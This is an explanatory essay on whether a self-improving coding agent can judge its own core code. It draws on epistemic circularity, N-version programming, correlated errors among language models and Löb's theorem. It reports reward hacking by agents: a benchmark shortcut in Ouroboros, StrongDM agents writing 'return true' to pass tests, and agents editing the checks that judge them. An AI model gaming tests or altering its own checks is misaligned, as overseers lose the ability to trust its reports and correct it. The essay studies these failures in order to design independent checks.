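# Can a self-improving agent judge whether its own core code is correct, and what can judge it instead?

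## What a self-improving agent changes, and what "correct" means

A self-improving agent is an AI system that changes its own reusable parts and then runs with them. Many current examples are coding agents, in which a large language model reads a code base, edits files, runs commands and fixes what fails. A coding agent is itself software, so it can work on its own code the same way it works on other code. Something must then decide whether the new version replaces the old one, and the most readily available judge is the agent that wrote the change.

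### The model and the code around it

A language model by itself produces text. It becomes an agent when a program gives it a task, carries out the actions it selects, returns the results and repeats this until some condition ends the run. That program is the agent's core code, which engineers also call a harness or scaffold. It consists of the loop, the tools the model can call, the standing instructions or prompts, the routine that assembles what the model sees at each step (its context), and the checks on what it may do. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents and sorts each one into the same seven subsystems: the agent loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, coordination of sub-agents, and extensions. The smallest agent has roughly 100 lines of code and no sub-agents, while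 the largest have about a million lines.

An agent can change itself in three ways. It can add to its stored notes and skills, which are records of earlier work and written procedures that it looks up during a task. It can edit its core code. It can also retrain its model, which changes the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's output. Suppose an agent keeps declaring tasks finished without running the tests. A note might remind it to run them. An edit to the core code might block submission until the tests have run on the latest edits. The agent in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) already has this rule. Further training might teach the model to run the tests without a reminder. The note works only when the agent retrieves and follows it, whereas the edited code, including any mistake in it, takes effect every time the agent tries to submit.

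*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 108 methods, 75 of them from 2026, and assigns each to one main target: assets (51), architecture (43) or model parameters (14). The survey counts tools and prompts as assets, along with memory and skills, so 43 probably understates the work on core code as defined above. Of the 14 commercial products it lists as of September 2026, only three document lasting changes to architecture, and none publicly documents weight updates that come from a user's repository.

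A change counts as self-improvement only if it lasts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's configuration, which carries over from task to task, from its passing state (intermediate plans, short-term working memory and cached computation), most of which disappears when the task ends. An agent that runs into an error and tries another approach has changed only its passing state.

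### Task code, core code and the adoption rule

Most of what a coding agent writes is task code, which is software for someone else. Improving a customer's program doesn't change the agent. Zhou and colleagues exclude even AlphaEvolve, a system that searches over candidate algorithms, from their definition because only the task program improves.

When a patch passes its tests, that is evidence that the patch works, but it does not establish that the agent has become better at writing patches. Zhou and colleagues point out that a valid patch can leave behind a lesson that is far too general, and a failed attempt can contain a correct diagnosis worth keeping. A working patch is easy to mistake for a better agent when the agent edits its own core code, because the patch is then part of the agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its source and tests the variants on coding benchmarks.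 A misleading note harms the tasks that retrieve it, but an error in core code, such as a faulty rule for ending a run, can harm every task the agent handles afterwards.

A proposed edit to the core code remains a candidate change until the agent starts to run with it. That step is adoption, and the survey expresses it as a rule. Let *A*ₜ be the agent's whole configuration (assets, architecture and weights) after *t* rounds of change, and let *C* be the configuration that the candidate change would produce. Then:

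*A*ₜ₊₁ = *C*, if the candidate passes;
*A*ₜ₊₁ = *A*ₜ, otherwise.

An agent may see an error at once, propose a remedy after several more failures and adopt it only days later. Its work doesn't change until it adopts the remedy. The rule doesn't specify who or what decides whether the candidate passes, or on what evidence. It also makes a false acceptance worse than a false rejection. A false rejection loses an improvement that the agent can propose again, whereas a false acceptance installs a fault in the program that will write the next candidate and perhaps judge it.

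Zhou and colleagues call an agent "self-evolving" only if the changes it keeps demonstrably help. That is a reasonable bar for a survey, but using it here would assume that a given change helps, which is what we need to find out.

### An edit tool that guesses

In a fictional example, an agent's core code includes an edit tool. The model sends the tool two strings, the text to replace and the new text. If the old text occurs exactly once in the file, the tool replaces it. Otherwise, the tool leaves the file unchanged and returns an error. The model often reproduces a line with slightly wrong spacing, and the resulting errors waste time. To reduce them, the agent proposes a change to the tool. When there is no exact match, the tool would search again, ignoring whitespace (spaces, tabs and line breaks), and replace the first match it finds.

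Suppose a file sets `timeout = 30` in two places, first in the routine for ordinary commands and then, more deeply indented, in the branch that runs tests. The agent is supposed to raise the test timeout to five minutes. It tells the tool to replace `timeout=30`, without the spaces. The original tool finds no match and rejects the edit. The changed tool finds two matches that differ only in indentation, rewrites the first and reports success. The file still runs and no error message appears, but tests still stop after 30 seconds and an ordinary command can now hang for five minutes. The agent will use this tool for all its later changes, including any attempt to repair the tool.

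The agent is made up, but its parts have counterparts in working systems. Its strict starting rule comes from Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, the documentation for the editing tool of its Claude models, which says that the old text must match exactly, including whitespace and indentation, and that anything other than one match should produce an error. The agent's motive also has a basis in real systems. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) found that agents using GPT-5-mini cost 38.7 per cent more to run when they had to use string replacement instead of a structure-aware edit command, although their accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points. Whitespace and formatting mismatches are one of three causes the paper lists, so the strict rule accounts for some unknown part of the extra cost.

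Some edit tools also use tolerant matching. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that tries nine matching rules in order and stops at the first success; one rule ignores all leading whitespace. The tool in *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026), a study of models that write Dart code, takes the first occurrence when the search text appears more than once. Its developers call this a heuristic, warn that it can silently edit the wrong instance, and suspect it contributed to some of the runs in which the model declared itself done while the code still failed its check.

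There are safer ways to get fewer refusals. The edit tool in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* also falls back on a whitespace-tolerant search, but it accepts only a unique match. When nothing matches, it returns the most similar line as a hint. *AT-AT* (2026), a method that rewrites an agent's tools based on its past runs, left the matching code of the coding agent OpenCode unchanged. The accepted change was still an edit to core code, but it altered only the English tool descriptions that the model reads, which now instruct it to re-read the file and copy the exact bytes.

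### Three senses of "correct"

Whether the fictional candidate is correct depends on which of three common meanings the word carries.

In one sense, code is correct if it meets its specification, a statement of what the code must and must not do. The candidate fails the old specification (one exact match or no edit) because it edits files that contain no exact match. But an agent that proposes new behaviour will usually supply a new specification too. If the new one adds "otherwise replace the first passage that matches when whitespace is ignored", the same code may meet it perfectly. Whether the code counts as correct therefore depends on who wrote the specification and when, and code that meets a bad specification will behave badly.

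In another sense, a change is correct if the agent scores better than its predecessor. Zhou and colleagues define the expected gain as

Δ*J* = E[ *s*(*A*ₜ₊₁, *q*; *B*) − *s*(*A*ₜ, *q*; *B*) ],

where *s* is the score on a task *q*, *B* is a budget that both versions share, and the average runs over tasks drawn from some stated distribution and over the randomness of the runs. A positive value means improvement on that kind of task at that budget, and no more than that. Suppose that in 1,000 tasks the tolerant edit tool rescues 30 that used to run out of budget and spoils 5 that used to succeed. The gain is 2.5 percentage points, and by this measure the change is an improvement. The survey also gives separate formulas for the newly solved share (here 3 per cent) and the newly failed share (0.5 per cent), which keep the five losses in view. If the tasks happened to contain no near-identical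 passages, there would be no losses to see.

In the remaining sense, code is correct if it does what its user wants. Someone who asks for a longer test timeout wants that line changed and every other line left alone, and would rather see an error than a false report of success. Users seldom write such things down, so this sense is different from meeting a specification. It is also the hardest to check, because the standard is in the user's mind and may not become definite until something has gone wrong.

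For any two of these senses, code can be correct in one but not the other. CTIM-Rover added a memory of earlier tasks to the repair agent AutoCodeRover, but it did not outperform AutoCodeRover in the configurations its developers tested. The survey reports no malfunction. The developers think the memories probably distracted the agent, so a component can apparently work as designed without raising the score.

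An agent can also score well without doing what the user asked. In *Ouroboros*, Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) audited their self-rewriting agent's benchmark runs and found a rewarded trial in which the agent had put content into a web server's folder in advance without completing the publishing pipeline that the task required. This shortcut was in a single piece of task code, but a change to core code that made such shortcuts more common would also raise the measured score.

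Code can also violate its specification and still do what the user wants. An editing tool that accepts a unique match despite a stray space breaks a rule requiring exact whitespace, but it usually makes the edit the user intended.

The fictional candidate may well meet its new specification and raise the score while failing the user whose timeout went to the wrong line. People can argue for a long time about whether to adopt it if some are judging it by the score and others by whether it works for the user.

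### The evidence that current systems use

The decision about a change can draw on external signals, meaning evidence whose standard and verdict do not come from the agent's own judgement. Compilers, tests, security scanners, execution traces, user constraints and version history can supply such evidence. Zhou and colleagues classify evidence by its content instead of its source. They labelled their 108 methods by hand, marking which of seven classes of evidence each one uses to construct, revise or select a lasting change.

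| Class in the survey | Methods, of 108 | What it contains | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution outcomes | 99 | Results of tests, builds and program runs | Compilers; tests |
| Trajectories | 87 | The agent's searches, edits, commands and retries | Execution traces |
| Diagnostics | 55 | Compiler messages, exceptions, test logs, tool errors | Compilers; tests; scanners; execution traces |
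| Model judgements | 43 | Critiques, rankings and scores from a language model or a learned reward | None of the six |
| Repository context | 37 | Issues, commits, diffs, dependencies, revisions | Version history |
| Quality attributes | 21 | Speed, resource use, security, maintainability | Scanners; performance tests |
| Human judgements | 5 | Reviews, corrections, acceptance or rejection, preferences | User constraints and human review |

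The classes overlap, and the average method uses a little over three of them. One failed integration test can supply four. The failure is an execution outcome, the stack trace is a diagnostic, the preceding tool calls are a trajectory, and the repository revision is the context in which the other three hold. The counts show how many methods use each class, not how reliable it is, and they cover changes to notes and weights as well as to core code. They also don't distinguish methods that use test results only to suggest an edit from methods that use them to accept or reject it.

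Even so, the evidence these methods use is spread unevenly across the three senses of "correct". Test results and measured runs, which 99 methods use, are evidence about specifications and scores. Only 5 methods use direct evidence of what people want. Some of the 37 methods that read repository context get indirect evidence of intentions, since an issue records what somebody asked for, but an old issue is weak evidence of whether today's user would accept a tool that guesses.

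A language model can assess things that no test encodes, and it costs less than a long benchmark run, so some methods use one to screen candidate changes before execution. Zhou and colleagues found that methods for evolving the harness rely on model judgements more than methods aimed at any other target, mostly to identify which component caused a failure before executable checks test the repair. Model judgements therefore influence changes to core code more than changes to anything else, and in a self-improving agent the model judging the change may be the same one that wrote it.

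## When a check on oneself is circular, and what makes a check independent

An agent that reviews its own core code has to run core code to do it. The loop determines how long the review lasts, the context routine selects the lines that the model sees, and the tools report what happened when the agent tried something. The case against trusting the resulting verdict has three steps:

1. The core code produces the agent's verdict on the core code.
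2. A fault in the core code can therefore corrupt the verdict.
3. If the fault corrupts the verdict in its own favour, the agent will approve the code whether or not the fault exists, so its approval is weak evidence that the fault is absent.

For example, suppose the agent adopts the edit tool that guesses and reviews it a week later from its records. The old tool returned an error on every tenth edit, while the new one has reported success on all 200 edits. The agent concludes that the change works. But the new tool also reports success when it changes the wrong line, so a week with many misplaced edits would have left the same record.

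A more careful agent has its old version judge the new one before adopting it. Faults introduced by the change then don't affect the judgment, but faults shared by both versions still can. The same model also writes the change and reviews it. If it failed to account for files with near-identical lines when writing the tool, it may well miss them again when reviewing it.

### Circular support in epistemology

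Philosophers have studied the same pattern in human knowledge. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way is to compile a track record by collecting many perceptual beliefs, counting the true ones and generalising. But to confirm that someone saw a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, a second person has to look, or examine a photograph, or read an instrument that has scanned the photograph, and all of these rely on the senses. The argument is circular because anyone who puts forward the premises is already relying on perception, even though the conclusion isn't itself a premise, as it is in "*p*, therefore *p*".

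Alston concludes that such an argument can still justify belief in its conclusion, as long as perception can justify beliefs without a prior proof of its reliability. But the argument can't rationally persuade someone who already doubts perception. In a later passage, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he concedes that if crystal-ball gazing were reliable, its own record would show that too. The argument therefore doesn't help anyone tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones, which is the help someone needs when deciding whether to adopt a change.

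Jonathan Vogel's example from 2000 is closer to the agent's situation. Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge but no evidence that it is reliable. Each day she reads the gauge, believes what it indicates about the tank, and notes that the reading matches the contents. After many days she infers from this perfect record that the gauge is reliable, just as the agent relied on its count of 200 success messages. Vogel calls this procedure bootstrapping and considers it illegitimate. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory that lets a source provide knowledge before one knows the source is reliable, because such a theory makes it too easy to know that the source is reliable.

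Roxanne knows before she starts that if the gauge is reliable, she will end up with support for saying so, and that nothing she observes will count against it. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum calls this a "no-lose investigation" and argues that no correct theory of justification allows one, because an inquiry that can't undermine a claim can't support it either. So before an agent checks itself, someone should be able to describe a result that would lead to rejection. The agent's check fails this test, because a misplaced edit could only have added another success message to its record.

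Asking a source whether it is reliable is circular, as is counting one's own successes. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, imagines a visitor to an island of truth-tellers, liars and people who answer at random. The visitor asks a stranger whether he is a truth-teller and believes him when he says yes. An agent that asks its own model whether its code is correct is doing much the same. Barnett defends a qualified version of the view that the mistake is to trust an unverified source about anything, and that asking it about itself is not especially wrong. If he is right, moving the judgement outside the agent isn't enough, because an outside scanner that nobody has tested on known faults is also an unverified source.

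### Objections to the argument

Many faults don't impair an agent's ability to judge its own code. An error in the routine that formats dates for a log file will hardly affect how the agent reviews code, so an ordinary review can find it. An agent can also notice some faults that do affect its judgement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alvin Goldman's point that if our eyes were randomly unreliable, they would give us many inconsistent beliefs and we would stop trusting them. Eyes that were systematically wrong would give no such warning. Similarly, an agent would soon notice an edit tool that picked lines at random, but it might not notice one that always edits the first match, because that tool behaves consistently.

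A more general objection is that all knowers rely on their own faculties. If a source could give us knowledge only after we had independently established its reliability, we would need a second source to do that, a third to check the second, and so on, and we would know nothing. Philosophers still disagree about which circular checks are acceptable. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that a blanket ban on them is unwarranted and that modest restrictions are enough, and *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) asks why a legitimate method shouldn't be able to certify itself.

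This objection is strong for perception and memory because we have nothing to put in their place. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise cogent argument for its reliability has to rely on that same source. An agent's core code isn't basic. A compiler, a comparison of the file before and after the edit, or a user who looks at the timeout setting can show that the agent is wrong without using its loop or its tools. Roxanne could likewise put a dipstick in the tank, and the fact that we all have to trust our eyes doesn't excuse her from doing so.

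An agent can still judge its own code to some extent. Its approval is weak evidence that the code is free of faults that would also bias the approval, but ordinary evidence that it is free of other faults. The approval alone doesn't show which kind of fault the code might have. If the agent rejects its code, the rejection keeps most of its value as evidence, because a fault that makes a judge lenient doesn't explain an objection. Whether a system can *prove* its own soundness is a separate question, and logic limits such proofs.

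### What a second check adds

How much a pass should raise confidence depends on how often faulty changes pass too. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

odds of correct after a pass = odds before × P(pass | correct) / P(pass | faulty).

The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose 80 per cent of candidate changes are correct, and a check passes 98 per cent of the correct ones and 30 per cent of the faulty ones. The odds rise from 4 to 4 × 0.98 / 0.30, or about 13.1, which is a probability of 92.9 per cent. The same calculation is easier to follow as a count of 1,000 changes:

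| Checks applied | Correct changes that pass | Faulty changes that pass | Share of passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 80.0% |
| One check | 784 | 60 | 92.9% |
| A second, independent check of the same quality | 768 | 18 | 97.7% |
| A second check with identical blind spots | 784 | 60 | 92.9% |
| A second check that misses 48 of the same 60 faults | 768 | 48 | 94.1% |
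| One self-check that a quarter of the faults corrupt | 784 | 95 | 89.2% |

The independent check catches 42 of the 60 faults that the first check missed. The check with the same blind spots as the first gives the same verdict on every change, so it catches none of the 60, and its approval adds no evidence, however often it is repeated. Wittgenstein compared this sort of confirmation to buying a second copy of the same newspaper to make sure that the first was right.

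The last row quantifies the circularity argument by assuming that 50 of the 200 faults make the judge approve everything, while the judge catches the other 150 at its normal rate and misses 45. One pass still raises confidence from 80 to 89.2 per cent. But the judge-corrupting faults grow from a quarter of all faults to more than half of those remaining. If the agent repeats the review, it may find some of the 45 but will never find any of the 50. Its rejections are less affected, and 105 of the 121 changes it rejects are faulty.

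Two checks are independent if the second is no more likely to pass a faulty change that the first has passed than one that the first has rejected, and if the same is true of correct changes. Two good independent checks will still agree most of the time, because most changes are correct and both checks pass them. To find out whether two checks are independent, someone has to look at the cases where one of them is wrong.

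### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known experiment on this question concerns N-version programming, in which several programmers write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a vote selects the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested whether versions do fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

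Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated acceptance tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all the versions on one million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

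Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, the listed failure rates would imply only about 127 such inputs, roughly a tenth of the actual number. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

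Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but fails in borderline cases at limited precision. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a line, the chosen vertex can be in the middle, making an angle of 180 degrees, as well as at one end. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved versions from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer's version contained several of them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and they don't blame the specification or contact between the students. They also suggest that compilers and tests tend to remove the faults peculiar to one version and leave the common ones, which would mean that checks become more alike in what they miss as the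 obvious faults disappear.

The experiment covered one application and small programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Its result means that nobody can calculate the reliability of a set of versions by multiplying their individual failure rates, though Knight and Leveson say multiple versions may still be useful. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence for software that must almost never fail. Cost used to limit the approach, but according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made extra versions cheap and people are trying it again.

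### Shared errors among language models

A different model can review a change that one model wrote, but this helps less if the two models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and architectures.

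The figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the share of one model's errors that another repeats. It is still directly relevant to a common way of judging, in which the judge works out its own answer and compares. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer exactly when it has made the same mistake. As expected, Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family. Judges understated the accuracy of stronger models, since a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it got wrong itself.

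Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions even if they have nothing in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is zero for models that agree no more than their accuracies imply. Their version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. Across 130 models from the same leaderboard operator, similarity rose with capability, even between models from different developers.

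Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the link remained when the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of answers correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 per cent against 41. The study shows only a correlation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse.

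A later measurement also seems to count against polling several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

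Some of this agreement in error may come from bad answer keys. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, in some cases because the test itself was flawed. These studies also measure answers to multiple-choice questions rather than faults in code, where there are many more ways to be wrong, so they don't supply a figure for the table above. How well agents judge their own code in practice has to be measured directly. Still, the studies make it unreasonable to use the 97.7 per cent row for two model judges without evidence that the two miss different faults.

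### Four questions to put to a signal

A check can pass a faulty change for reasons unrelated to how strict it looks. The examples so far suggest four questions to ask about any external signal.

A check is less independent when the agent writes both the change and the specification, because the same misunderstanding can enter both. If the author of a test suite never considered the case of two near-identical lines, the tolerant edit tool will pass the tests no matter who runs them.

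When an agent checks itself by running the check through its own core code, a fault in that code can determine which version of a file is checked or which part of the result comes back. Running the check in a separate program that starts from a clean copy prevents this.

A check is less independent if the agent can edit it. An agent that can change the tests, the pass mark or the program that applies them can turn a failure into a pass without improving its code. It may do so in good faith, for example because it has concluded that the failing test is out of date.

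A check that the agent can't alter may still share the agent's blind spots. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students at two universities independently wrote programs to the same specification, and some of the programs failed on the same inputs.

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. StrongDM, which makes access-management software, has coding agents write and test its products, and no human reviews the code. According to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, the agents at one stage wrote `return true`, which passed the tests and did nothing useful. The company responded by writing step-by-step descriptions of how real customers would use the software and hiding them from the agents. This change improves the answers to the questions about the standard and about editing. But a model judges whether the software satisfied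 the customer, and the commentary objects that the builder and inspector may then miss the same errors. The measurements of shared errors make that a reasonable worry, though they don't show how often it happens at StrongDM.

### If the agent has to read the result

The agent still has to interpret any signal, however independent, which seems to undermine the argument so far. The compiler's message reaches the model through the context routine, and a fault in that routine might cut off the line that reports the error. Alston made the same point about the goldfinch photograph, which someone still has to look at.

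A check is independent with respect to particular faults. The dipstick will reveal a stuck gauge, but it may not reveal a problem with Roxanne's eyesight, because she reads both with the same eyes. Similarly, comparing the file before and after an edit can expose an edit tool that changes the wrong line, even though the agent reads the comparison through its own core code. The comparison can't be relied on to expose a context routine that drops lines, because that routine may also drop the line that would show the fault.

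A program outside the agent's core code can also act on the compiler's result. It can read the exit status, the number a program returns to report success or failure, and refuse to install a change that fails to compile, however the agent interprets the error message. The agent then needs to understand the message only to repair its code. People have to trust the outside program, and it can have faults of its own. But it can be short, it can stay the same while the agent changes, and its users can test it on changes they already know are faulty.

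## What a system can and cannot prove about itself

Anyone can check a formal proof line by line without trusting its author, so if an agent proved its new core code correct, people wouldn't have to rely on its judgement. Three theorems from logic and computer science limit this plan, including Löb's theorem, which blocks one natural design for a self-improving agent. The theorems fall far short of proving that no system can judge itself, although people sometimes cite them for that claim.

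### The three theorems

Rice's theorem (1953) is about programs in general. Write φₑ for the function that program *e* computes, which may be undefined on inputs where *e* runs forever. Let *P* be a property that some of these functions have and others lack. Then

no algorithm decides, for every program *e*, whether φₑ has *P*.

An edit tool may be required to change a file only if the old text occurs in it exactly once, but no algorithm can test every program for this property. If one could, we could use it to determine whether any program *M* halts. We would build an edit tool that first runs *M* and then, if *M* finishes, overwrites the first rough match it finds. This tool has the property exactly when *M* runs forever, so testing it would determine whether *M* halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

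Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) is about formal theories, which are sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is one. Write *T* ⊢ φ for "*T* proves φ", and □φ for the same claim expressed as a statement in *T*'s own language. *T* is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1. If *T* is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, then

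*T* ⊬ ¬□(0 = 1),

which means that *T* can't prove its own consistency. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent, so the proof would exist whether or not anything was wrong. Roxanne's check on her fuel gauge had the same defect.

Löb's theorem (1955) is more general:

if *T* ⊢ □φ → φ, then *T* ⊢ φ.

*T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can already prove. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is 0 = 1. To prove the general result, assume that *T* proves □φ → φ, and take a self-referential sentence ψ that *T* can show to be equivalent to □ψ → φ. Reasoning inside *T*, suppose that *T* proves ψ. Then *T* proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, since a theory of this strength can verify its own proofs, so it proves φ. By the assumption, φ is true.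 This argument establishes □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ, so *T* proves ψ. *T* therefore also proves □ψ, and φ follows.

### A machine that changes itself only after a proof

The Gödel machine is a theoretical design for an agent that changes its code only when it has proved the change worthwhile. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) gives it an initial program *p* with two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, while the other searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms that describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, which inputs count as reward, what the designers know about the environment, and the text of *p* itself. (Including this text is possible because a program can print its own text.) Another axiom states the utility function *u*, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

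While the first part works, the second tries out programs that write proofs. In round *i* it runs every such program *w* whose assigned probability *P*(*w*) is at least 2⁻ⁱ, and gives it 2ⁱ*P*(*w*) steps, so the likelier programs get more time but every program gets a turn eventually. A program can add a line to its proof only through a few fixed instructions, which append an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record the current contents of part of the memory. This keeps invalid steps out. Each program also writes a candidate change, and the search succeeds when the last line of the proof is a "target theorem" about that candidate:

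*u*(state at time *t*₁ with the switch on) > *u*(state at time *t*₁ with the switch off).

The machine hands control to the candidate if the switch is on, and otherwise continues running *p*, which would keep searching for other candidates. Once it has the theorem, the machine checks that there is still time before *t*₁, turns the switch on and runs the candidate, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

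The "off" side of the comparison includes everything *p* might find later. This lets Schmidhuber prove that, if the axioms are consistent, switching now has higher utility than waiting for an alternative. He accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful. That restriction is severe in practice, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, despite its name, replaces the proof with experiments.

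The procedure does not show that the axioms are true or that *u* measures what anyone wants. If the designers of a Gödel machine defined reward as the number of edits that its edit tool reports as successful, the machine could correctly prove that the guessing tool is an improvement by that measure. If *u* were sensible but an axiom falsely stated that no file contains two lines differing only in whitespace, the proof would be valid, but the tool would still change the wrong timeout. The machine can replace its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one, so the designers' original choice governs every later standard. People have to supply the axioms and the original utility function and take responsibility for them.

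### The Löbian obstacle

Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the machine can't prove this from those axioms. This becomes a practical difficulty when the machine's successor will also act on proofs. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building agents very similar to themselves, and called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

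*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) analyzes a simple agent design. The agent has a fallback action that is acceptable but unambitious, such as doing nothing. A clever component that nobody fully trusts suggests a different action, along with a proof in a theory *T* that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. Anyone who believes that the theorems of *T* are true can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback.

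Now suppose the suggested action is to install a successor of the same design, perhaps with a faster suggester. The agent doesn't know what the successor will do, so it has to argue in general terms. The successor will either take its own fallback, which the agent has already found acceptable, or take an action that comes with a proof that it is at least as good. To get from "there is a proof" to "it is at least as good", the agent needs a general principle,

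*T* ⊢ □φ → φ, for every statement φ of the relevant kind,

where □ now refers to proofs in the successor's theory. If the successor also uses *T*, Löb's theorem applies, and *T* must already prove every φ. One such φ is that an arbitrary action is at least as good as the new fallback. *T* would therefore prove that the fallback is the worst possible policy, and if the principle covers 0 = 1 as well, *T* is inconsistent. A consistent *T* doesn't contain the principle, so the agent can't use this argument to approve the successor. The people who designed the agent used the same argument to approve *it*, but they believed in *T* from outside.

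Adding the principle as an axiom makes matters worse. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for a certain button to be pressed at some point. The agent considers waiting one step. It reasons that at the next step its successor will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so waiting is fine. The agent reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses plain ZFC can't justify waiting, so it presses the button.

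Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle and another one. Before a Gödel machine switches to new code, it has to prove a "target theorem", which states that switching is strictly better than continuing with its present proof searcher. The machine can't prove that its axioms are consistent, so it can't rule out that the present searcher will one day use a contradiction to "prove" some switch worthwhile, and that this switch will happen to be the best one possible. It therefore can't show that any particular switch is better than continuing. Schmidhuber says that a target theorem already accounts for all later self-changes. Both claims can be true, because the machine may never find a target theorem.

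### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to let each successor use a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, and let each *T*ₙ₊₁ be *T*ₙ plus the principle that whatever *T*ₙ proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆, and so on down to ZFC. Each successor can prove less than the one before, and after seven rewrites the agent can't approve another this way. Fallenstein and Soares don't consider this satisfactory.

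They find an earlier result of Fallenstein's more promising: an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory proves that certain theorems of the next are true. Because the sequence is infinite, an agent can justify any number of rewrites. But the proofs cover only statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a computer can check each instance. "At no step does the AI destroy the world" has this form if the environment is computable. "Someone eventually presses the button" doesn't, because no finite number of steps can refute it.

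Fallenstein and Soares examined how an agent can judge a more capable successor in their paper on "Vingean reflection", published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they worked, and summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015). An agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as capable as the successor, so it has to approve the successor on abstract grounds. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make against Kasparov, but they understood how it searched and had good reason to believe that its search was aimed at winning. Because this kind of approval doesn't rest on any particular action, it depends on the abstract description being right. Fallenstein and Soares found no better formal model of such reasoning than proof, so Löb's theorem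 applies here too, though they thought real agents were unlikely to rely on proof alone.

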